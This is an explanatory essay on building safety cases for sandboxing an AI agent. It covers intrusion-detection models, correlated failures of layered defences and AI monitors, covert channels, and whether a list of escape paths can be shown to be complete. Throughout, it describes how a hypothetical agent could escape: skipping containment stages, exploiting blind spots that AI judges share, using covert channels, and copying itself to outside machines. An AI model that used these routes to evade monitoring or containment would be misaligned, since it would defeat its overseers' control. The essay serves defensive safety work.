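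Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, tried to work out how good an intruder has to be to last that long. They built the model at CNA, an American research organisation, with funding from the US Navy. Two sides send intruders into each other's networks, and a countdown determines how long each intruder needs to reach its objective. At every time step, each of the defender's *n* tools has a chance to detect the intruder. If tool *i* has a basic detection chance *pᵢ*, and the intruder's software is *w* times as hard to detect as the baseline, the chance that all the tools miss is

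(1 − *p*₁/*w*)(1 − *p*₂/*w*)…(1 − *pₙ*/*w*).

This is the product from the one-success formula with the roles reversed, because the intruder must get past every tool at every time step.

If a defender checks for intruders once on each of 220 working days a year, an intruder must evade 99.77% of the checks for an intrusion to last two years on average. If the defender has five equally good tools, each can have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of detecting the intruder on a given day. With a hundred tools, each can have only about a 1 in 44,000 chance. Spey and Rogozinski concluded that such an intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at looking.

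Another explanation, less flattering to the defender, is that the tools do not cover the places where intruders hide. The model combines the chance that a tool misses an intruder on a given day with the chance that it could never detect that intruder. A tool that sometimes misses an intruder will probably detect it eventually, but a tool that does not cover the router where the intruder is hiding will miss it on all 440 days. Repeating the check adds nothing in that case, as with the search for a password that is not in the files. Mandiant's findings favour this explanation, because many of the longest intrusions were on network devices that cannot run the usual detection software.

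Spey and Rogozinski tested the model using 1,301 records of intrusions that lasted days or longer, from a public database of security incidents. If the chance of detection stays constant, longer intrusions should be progressively rarer. They fitted this pattern separately to durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years, and it accounted for 79% to 95% of the variation. But the fits imply different detection rates, with a 25% chance per day for intrusions recorded in days and only a 31% chance per year for those recorded in years. Sorting intrusions by length would produce some of this difference. Even so, a safety case that used an average detection rate from such data could badly overestimate the chance of catching the stealthiest intruders. The database also contains few, if any, intrusions that defenders never discovered.

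The model gives one practical reason to improve existing tools before buying more. A second tool nearly doubles the protection of the first, but adding an eleventh to ten equally good ones adds no more protection than making each of the ten 10% better. Training staff to use the ten properly might achieve the same gain.

### Skipped stages, ignored alerts and late responses

The kill chain protects a defender only if the intruder has to pass through every stage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of its findings, describes spies who took over routers and similar devices and read the data and passwords passing through them, without needing to enter the computers behind them. Other attackers took control of the software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and copied whole disks without logging in to those machines, so any alarms inside them had nothing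 to detect. Developers often use virtual machines as sandboxes, so an agent that broke into the software running them might avoid the monitoring inside its sandbox in the same way.

An agent that can skip stages is much more likely to succeed. Suppose one of the sandbox's files contains a password to a storage account outside the company, and an agent that gets past the first stage can use it to skip the other two. Its chance of success per attempt rises from 0.8% to 20%. If the developer still catches one attempt in five, the chance of eventual success rises from 3.8% to 50%.

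Detection also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. The US Senate Commerce Committee's staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applies the seven stages to a large theft from the retailer Target, relying on press reports and outside experts. The thieves stole login details from a refrigeration contractor and entered Target's network on 12 November 2013. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software flagged suspicious activity on a server. On 30 November, when the thieves installed the program that would send out the stolen data, a second detection system raised an urgent alert, and it did so again when they updated the program. The security team did not respond, and had not allowed the system to delete such programs automatically. The thieves began sending the data out on 2 December. Target's executives learned of the breach ten days later, from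 the US Department of Justice. The thieves took records on as many as 110 million customers.

The committee's staff repeated the principle that a defender has to stop only one step, and listed opportunities to do so at every stage. Target had detected the intruders several times and still lost the data. One alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff thought that Target's security team might have dismissed it if the system raised many false alarms. Jha and colleagues likewise write that sensors that report everything suspicious raise so many false alarms that administrators often switch them off.

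In the formula, *d* is therefore the chance of noticing an attempt multiplied by the chance that staff act on what they notice. A monitor that flags one attempt in five gives a *d* of 20% only if staff stop the agent after every flag. If they act on one flag in a hundred, *d* falls to 0.2%, and the agent's chance of eventual success rises from 3.8% to 80%. A safety case that measures only how often the monitor raises an alert could miss this difference.

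Target's staff had two days between the urgent alert and the theft, but defenders may now have much less time. Mandiant found that groups which specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is not itself the harm, and the second group may wait before using its access. Still, a security team that treats the first break-in as minor and leaves it until morning could find a far more dangerous intruder already inside and equipped.

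The intruder's dilemma is weakest against an intruder who needs little time. A defender with a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each day will catch about half of those who need two weeks, but only one in twenty of those who need one day. One remedy is to raise the alarm earlier. One version of Ngo's design places decoys to maximize the time between an intruder's first contact with a decoy and the capture of the main administrator account. Another remedy is to let software stop the intruder without waiting for a person, as Target could have done. This is probably necessary against an AI agent that can take many steps while someone reads the first alert, although every false alarm will then interrupt legitimate work.

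When a harm is permanent, detecting the intruder helps only if it happens before the harm is done. Target removed most of the malicious software by 15 December, but by then criminals had the card numbers and could sell them. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups now delete their victims' backups before making their demands, so that the victims have to pay or rebuild. In the three-stage example, the harm becomes permanent when the agent finishes copying itself to a computer elsewhere, because the copy will keep running even if the developer then shuts down the original.

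## How much do layers of defence help if they can fail together?

An agent that had to pass three stages, with a 20% chance at each, had a 0.8% chance of escaping on one attempt. That figure came from multiplying the three chances, which is correct only if the stages are independent. If the agent gets through all three whenever it gets through one, its chance is 20%, and two of the stages add no protection. We can't tell from the individual figures alone which is closer to the truth.

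Layered defence, also called defence in depth, is appealing largely because the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, they do so one time in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one. The value of extra layers therefore depends on how common shared failure is, meaning two or more defences failing together because they have the same weakness.

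### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. This relied on the teams making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

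Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

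Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They also said that using several versions could still help, though less than the theory predicted.

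In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 115 cases, but this happened in 429. Programs written by different agents in different languages contained the same geometrical mistake.

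Even so, when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group contained. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the others failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the same few shared mistakes.

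### Why hard attacks get past several layers

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately written programs fail together. The same mathematics applies when the programs are replaced by defences and the inputs by attacks.

Let θ be how hard a given attack is to stop, measured as the probability that a layer misses it. Suppose that two layers are equally good and work separately, so that on any particular attack, a miss by one has no effect on the other. Both then miss that attack with probability θ². The chance that both miss an attack picked at random is the average of θ² over all attacks, which is

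P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average miss rate, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between attacks. Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates gives E[θ]², which is too low unless every attack is equally hard. This happens even if the layers never affect each other, because an attack that one layer misses is probably a hard one, and the next layer is more likely to miss it too.

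Eckhardt and Lee used an invented example, in which some inputs were harder than others, to show how far off the assumption of independent failures could be. Each program failed about once in 5,000 runs on average. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail over 100,000 times less often than one. With the uneven difficulty, they failed only about a hundred times less often, and it took 17 programs to match the reliability of five independent ones.

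### Three layers and one hard kind of attack

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 90% of a hard kind that makes up 5% of attacks. The average miss rate of each layer is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or 5.45%. Assuming independence, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.0545³, or 0.016%. The true figure is

0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ = 3.6%,

which is about 225 times higher. Almost all the attacks that get through are of the hard kind. An attacker who knows this and uses only the hard kind gets through 0.9³, or 73%, of the time.

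| Number of layers | Assuming independence | True figure | Attacker picks the hard kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45% | 5.45% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 4.1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.016% | 3.6% | 73% |
| 10 | less than one in a trillion | 1.7% | 35% |

It would take 55 of these layers to reach the 0.016% miss rate calculated for three independent layers. Improving the layers against ordinary attacks would not help, because three layers would still miss 3.6% of all attacks even if they stopped every ordinary one. A developer who had tested the layers only on ordinary attacks would measure a 1% miss rate for each, multiply the three rates together, and report a risk of one in a million.

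Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still has to reason about what is likely, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do, even if the attacker may. In this example, though, the defender should not treat the 5% share of hard attacks as fixed, because an agent will use them more often as it learns which attacks work, and the risk will rise from 3.6% towards 73%.

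Littlewood and Strigini also explain how layers could fail together less often than independent layers would. Keeping the layers separate, with different teams and equipment, can at best make their failures independent. But a designer who knows what one layer tends to miss can choose another that is strongest against those attacks. Suppose the developer pairs one of the original layers with a new one that misses 10% of ordinary attacks but only 1% of the hard kind. The new layer looks worse when tested alone, with an average miss rate of 9.6%. But together the two miss only 0.14% of attacks, compared with 4.1% for two of the original layers and 0.52% if the new pair failed independently. An attacker who picks the hard kind now succeeds 0.9% of the time instead of 81%.

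### What containment layers have in common

Layers around an AI can also fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a password. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of finding a password that opens all three stages of the earlier example, and otherwise has to pass them one by one. Its chance of escaping on one attempt rises from 0.8% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Strengthening the individual stages can't bring the risk below 5% unless the developer also deals with the password.

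Shared software has the same effect. If the sandbox and its monitor run on one operating system, a single flaw in that system may let the agent escape and disable the monitor. A shared administrator poses a similar risk. If one person can change the gateway's rules, pause the monitor and delete the logs, an agent that deceives that person or takes over their account defeats all three defences at once, even though a diagram of the system would show them as separate layers.

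The layers may also use the same underlying model. Developers often have one AI model check another's work, and the checker may have been trained on much the same data or even be a copy of the model it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how defence in depth, which relies on independent layers, could fail when related models write, defend and test a piece of software. If they share a blind spot, the first model can introduce a flaw that the others overlook.

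Dung and Mai looked for similar overlaps among seven techniques for making AI systems safe by training or design. They listed seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for a safer system. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once, though the techniques also differ noticeably. Their comparison was theoretical, so it can show where to look for shared failures but not how often they happen.

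### Do AI safeguards fail together in practice?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often defences fail together when they review an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. The test used 1,119 actions, of which the defences should have blocked 560. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

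Yang also paired a judge with 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action and use no AI. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the judge did, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. When Yang counted an action as missed unless a defence stopped it, two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing a judge from a different company made little difference.

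A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed. A developer who reported only the rules' improved accuracy would mislead a reviewer into thinking the whole system had become safer.

Despite these results, simple rules and an AI judge can still fail together. In the main test, Yang detected no link between their failures but could not establish that they were independent. On a set of actions that the rules did not cover well, the rules missed 53%. On another team's data, where every layer missed most of the cases, the rules and the judges failed together much more often. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and one who knew the rules could look for actions that none of them matched.

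Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why a judge from another company may add so little. If two layers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

ρ was about 0.43 for Yang's two judges. Replacing one judge with a less similar model lowers ρ, but if the new model is also less accurate, its higher miss rate can cancel the benefit. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%).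 With another way of reading the judgements, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

Layers of defence may still fail together when the models are more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with more overlap between models that have the same developer or base architecture. A better monitor will make fewer mistakes, but the agent may share a larger proportion of them.

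Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that seven layered safeguards did not fail independently, and that differences in difficulty explained much of the overlap in their failures.

### One strong barrier or several weaker ones?

If a hard attack can get past every layer of a certain kind, a developer might do better to build one strong barrier that people can check thoroughly. An attacker who can beat one weak layer may need little extra effort to beat ten. Each added layer also brings software that may have its own flaws, and makes the safety case harder to follow.

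*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) gives a mathematical reason for wanting at least one barrier of this kind. Its example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

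Let *pA* be the chance that the main system fails on a random demand, and *pB* the chance that the backup contains any design fault. If the backup has no fault, it always works (leaving aside broken parts). If it has one, then in the worst case it fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both systems fail on a given demand is therefore at most *pA* × *pB*. Multiplying is valid even if some demands are harder than others, because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If *pA* is one in a thousand and *pB* is one in a hundred, for example, the risk is at most one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add that assessors' doubts about the two numbers may still be linked, for instance if both estimates rely on the same mistaken assumption.

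A similar barrier for an AI agent might be a gateway that lets through only a few fixed types of message and is small enough for engineers to prove that it works. But an agent that can choose its attacks may be able to beat the more complex layers every time, so a cautious developer would set *pA* to 1. The limit on the risk is then *pB*, so a 1% doubt about the gateway leaves a risk of up to 1%, far above the target of one in ten million in some safety cases. The proof also wouldn't cover routes that bypass the gateway.

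Several imperfect layers can still be useful, because an extra layer lowers the risk if it stops something the others miss. Littlewood and Rushby cite Airbus flight-control systems that used differently designed software and had run for years, apparently without a critical failure. This is encouraging evidence about accidents, but aircraft software does not usually face an opponent looking for the cases it handles worst.

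Layers can also make an attacker's search slower and easier to notice. Suppose the agent facing the three similar layers doesn't know which attacks are hard to block and tries them at random. Each attempt gets through 3.6% of the time, and each blocked attempt gives the developer a chance to catch the agent. If staff shut it down after any blocked attempt, its chance of ever escaping is 3.6%. If each blocked attempt has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a shutdown, that rises to 27%. An agent that could work out in advance which attacks are hard to block would give the developer far fewer chances to catch it, because its first attempt would get through 73% of the time.

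A developer can combine the two approaches, as the builders of Sizewell B did, by backing up more complex monitoring with a small gateway that engineers can check. The safety case could then multiply the monitoring's failure rate by the probability that the gateway has a flaw, as long as that failure rate was measured with attacks at least as hard to stop as those the agent would choose. For layers without such a gateway, the developer would have to run the same attacks against all of them together and report how many got through.

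## Can a list of escape paths be shown to be complete?

Running the same attacks against every layer of a sandbox shows how many of those attacks get through, but it gives no information about attacks that nobody has tried. The claim that the list includes every escape path that matters therefore needs separate evidence.

That evidence is hard to get. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure when an attack succeeds, but no observation shows that a system is secure. If a defender meets every goal on a list, the claim that this is enough fails as soon as an attacker "steps outside" the list. Until then, the defender can't tell from observation whether the list is complete.

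Herley's argument is about claims with no end date. A safety case usually covers a fixed period, such as the three months in the robotics draft, and afterwards people can check whether the agent got out, but the developer still has to decide at the start. Herley adds that lists of defences tend only to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a defence but no observation can justify removing one. A long list may therefore reflect years of additions more than a thorough search.

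### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1970s. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and combine them. His team's 1975 study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that would cause it.

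Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a group under Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. They did not reject the method, but asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the total risk.

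The group disagreed about whether the study met this standard. In the three years since it appeared, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double the estimate. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised warning of a major accident type missing from the study, except perhaps a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to be highly confident about the sum of all known and unknown sequences.

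The more optimistic members relied on operating experience, which a developer with a new model and a new sandbox mostly lacks. An agent might also look for gaps in the analysis, which reactor faults don't do.

Rasmussen's team examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made a certain kind of meltdown ten times less likely, but many of the 98 others lacked it. An AI developer who reuses a list of escape paths from an earlier sandbox takes a similar risk, even if the list was complete for that sandbox.

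The NRC now calls this problem "completeness uncertainty". Its current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), separates known omissions from unknown ones. If a plant's risk model leaves out earthquakes, for example, the operator can add them or use a pessimistic estimate to show that they make little difference. Neither is possible for unknown omissions, so the guidance relies on other methods, such as safety margins, and also recommends a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

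Safety margins are more useful in a reactor than in a sandbox, because many unforeseen reactor accidents would still produce heat and pressure, which a stronger vessel can withstand. If a sandbox blocks ten escape paths and an agent finds an eleventh, strengthening the ten blocks may not stop it.

### Lampson's list of leaks

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when they tried to confine programs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. A developer has the same problem with an AI agent that handles secrets.

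Lampson listed seven possible leaks, numbered from zero. The program might remember the data until its owner next used it, write the data to the owner's files, put it in a temporary file that the owner could read, or send the owner a message. The last three are less obvious:

- The program could encode a few bits of data in the bill for its services.
- It could open and close a file that the owner's program also tries to open, so that "busy" means one and "free" means zero.
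- It could vary how hard it works the computer, while the owner's program measures the effect on the machine's performance.

Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, because nobody designed the load on a computer to carry information. Researchers now also use the term for the file trick.

He argued that because the supervisor, the software that manages the other programs, has to guard against every possible leak, its designers must "enumerate them all and then … block each one". He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as sufficient because they covered every kind of leak he could think of. He also gave a rule that needs no list, forbidding the confined program from calling on any other program, but considered it impractical because even ordinary input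 and output involve the supervisor.

Later researchers kept finding channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that the core of an experimental secure operating system satisfied a standard security model. Its designer then explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to a program without that access by using up the disk quota. Other researchers found channels in the movement of a disk's arm, in network message headers and in the choice between two keys for signing a permitted message. Competition for a computer's internal connections could carry thousands of bits per second and was nearly unavoidable. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims in general have to develop this way, with counterexamples guiding their revision.

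Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead of closing every channel. US guidelines treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. At that rate, an agent would need about 2,500 years to send out a one-terabyte copy of a model. But Millen notes that the most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second. A rate limit can therefore block one path to harm and leave another open. It also applies only to channels the designers know about.

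Most covert channels are difficult to use, because someone has to plant a program that finds the secret and run another that receives it. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had tried, but Millen reports that the security specialist Bob Morris eventually answered "yes" at a workshop.

### Methods for finding missing paths

Fault trees are one of several systematic ways engineers look for missing paths. They are good at finding combinations of failures, but the analysts have to know that the failures are possible and see how they connect. Lewis and colleagues found that the method could in principle handle accidents that span several trees, because the Reactor Safety Study had identified some. The remaining question was whether the study's analysts had been "wise enough" to find all the significant ones. Lewis and colleagues were less satisfied with how the study treated failures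 with a common cause.

An attack tree applies the same reasoning to a deliberate attacker, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it as branches below. Analysts looking for broken defences can easily miss an attack that uses a feature as designed, such as Lampson's bill.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component might fail and what would happen next. They are unlikely to forget a component this way, but they can easily miss harm that requires two faults at once.

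System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts draw a diagram of which people and devices control each part of the system, and what information they receive. They then ask how each command could lead to harm, for example by coming too late or not at all. In a sandbox, one command might be to pause the agent, and the analysts would ask what happens if the agent has already started a program on another machine. STPA will still miss a path through anything absent from the diagram, and few people would include processor load as a way to send messages.

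An outside red team may notice what the designers take for granted. But its members have limited time and their own habits, and a team that finds one impressive escape path may stop looking for others. If it finds nothing, that may be because the system is secure or because the team wasn't good enough.

All these methods can miss dangerous combinations of individually harmless weaknesses. Suppose an agent can write to a log folder, another program copies that folder to an office computer every night, and a maintenance tool on the office computer runs any script it finds there. A reviewer could reasonably dismiss each fact, but together they let the agent run code outside the sandbox. 100 such weaknesses form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A program that builds attack graphs can search through these combinations, but only if someone has entered the weaknesses in its model. Reviewers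 who discard minor weaknesses first to save time will miss the combinations.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest using STPA, FMEA and third-party assessments to support the claim that a developer has identified all the major areas of risk. For cyberattacks, they separate known kinds from novel ones, which may be impossible to foresee. A developer would have to show that it watches for novel attacks, will revise the safety case when they appear, and can respond effectively. This is close to the NRC's approach, and it works only if the developer can act in time. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline after release, because people can copy it.

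### Estimating how many flaws remain

It may be possible to estimate how many entries are missing even if nobody can identify them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws there are.

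Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a sandbox, a second team working separately finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 30. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 20 × 15/10 = 30.

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 flaws, which leaves about five undiscovered.

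The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both teams will find them, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. For example, the same counts could come from a system with 110 flaws, of which 10 are obvious and 100 obscure. Both teams find the obvious ones, the first team also finds 10 obscure ones, and the second finds five. If they find the obscure flaws at random, there is a 58% chance that they find none of the same ones. In that case, the formula would again give 30, but 85 flaws would remain undiscovered instead of five.

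Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested such estimates on documents whose flaws they already knew, using data from professional inspectors at a NASA centre. The methods tended to underestimate the number of flaws. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. Briand and colleagues recommended using at least four inspectors and a model that allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining flaws, because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions.

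Errors in matching can instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how mistakes in identifying animals from genetic samples create "ghost" individuals that are never recaptured. If the two teams describe three of their ten shared flaws too differently for anyone to match them, the overlap falls to seven and the estimate rises to 43. Teams that specialise in different parts of the system will also have a small overlap, even if few flaws remain undiscovered.

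A small overlap is still a useful warning. In Anderson's example of a program with a million equally obscure bugs, two teams that each found 10,000 would have only about 100 in common. The formula would correctly give a million, and both lists would clearly be incomplete. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the lists are nearly complete, because the teams may have looked in the same places. This is more likely if both teams use similar AI models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

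### When the adversary searches differently

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws searchers like the two teams could find. An agent that searches differently may find flaws that neither team could have found, and the overlap between the teams' findings can't be used to estimate how many of those exist. Two teams of network specialists might agree on nearly every flaw in the network without ever examining the software that runs the virtual machines.

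Another method, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, has the same limitation. It estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw, rather than the number of flaws. If testers file *n* reports and *s* flaws appear in exactly one report each, the estimate is *s*/*n*. With 200 reports and four such flaws, the estimate is 2%. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare flaws a fuzzer has found help predict the ones it has not found, but only within that fuzzer's search space.

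Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same fraction to estimate how likely a user is to meet an undiscovered bug. They stress that the reports must come from users, since a bug that a fuzzer rarely triggers might affect many people. By the same logic, estimating what an agent trying to escape a sandbox will find requires reports from similarly capable agents that are also trying to escape.

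The fraction they call an upper bound is one only on average, so a safety case would need a larger margin. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of runs after 25 reports, and in 89% after 100.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider bugs hidden behind other bugs. They argue that the hidden bugs need no separate estimate, because no more users can reach them than get past the first bug. This reasoning fails if an agent gets past the first barrier more often than the testers did. For example, if the testers never left the sandbox, they learned nothing about the weaknesses of the network outside it.

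Past incidents offer a more direct check. If 3 of the last 50 minor breaches used a route that was missing from the list at the time, roughly 6% of future breaches might also use an unlisted route. This estimate is at least based on how real adversaries behaved, though a new model may search in ways that earlier ones did not.

### Listed risk plus unlisted risk

An incomplete list does not make a safety case useless, but the case has to count what may be missing:

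total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk.

Unlisted risk is the expected harm from escape paths missing from the list. If every escape does the same harm, we can express this risk as the probability of escape through an unlisted path.

Suppose each of the ten listed paths has a 0.1% chance of letting the agent out, for a total listed risk of about 1%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the list omits a path that matters, and a 50% chance that the agent would use such a path if there were one. The omission then adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which brings the total to about 3.5%. This is more than triple the listed risk, so the omission is significant by the standard Lewis and colleagues used for reactors.

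Making all ten blocks perfect would reduce the total to 2.5%. Halving the chance of a missing path instead, with the blocks unchanged, would reduce it to 2.25%. In this example, the developer would do better to spend the next month searching for paths than strengthening blocks.

The risk from unlisted paths also depends on the agent. If a more capable agent would find and use the missing path 90% of the time, that risk rises to 4.5%, even though the sandbox and the list haven't changed.

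The problem is far worse for a safety case that sets a very low limit on risk. Suppose every listed path is perfectly blocked and the agent would use a missing path half the time. To keep the risk of escape below one in ten million, the developer would have to show that the chance of a missing path is below one in five million. Neither red teams nor overlap estimates can support such a low figure.

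### The chance that the argument is wrong

A missing path is one example of a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how we should treat a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

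P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. In the sandbox example, the argument is flawed if the list omits a path that matters, and the second term accounts for most of the 3.5%.

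Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. An escape path missing from the list is an error in the model. The same kind of error affected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers used a model that left out a reaction involving lithium-7. That reaction supplied most of the energy. The explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

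Their main examples are safety reports for particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Two other researchers found a flaw in it after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so finding a flaw does not always mean the danger was greater. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites spoken remarks by a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider even lower, below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that small is a poor guide to the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

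One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk just as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Their reply applies to a risk limit of one in ten million, but much less to a safety case with a 10% risk.

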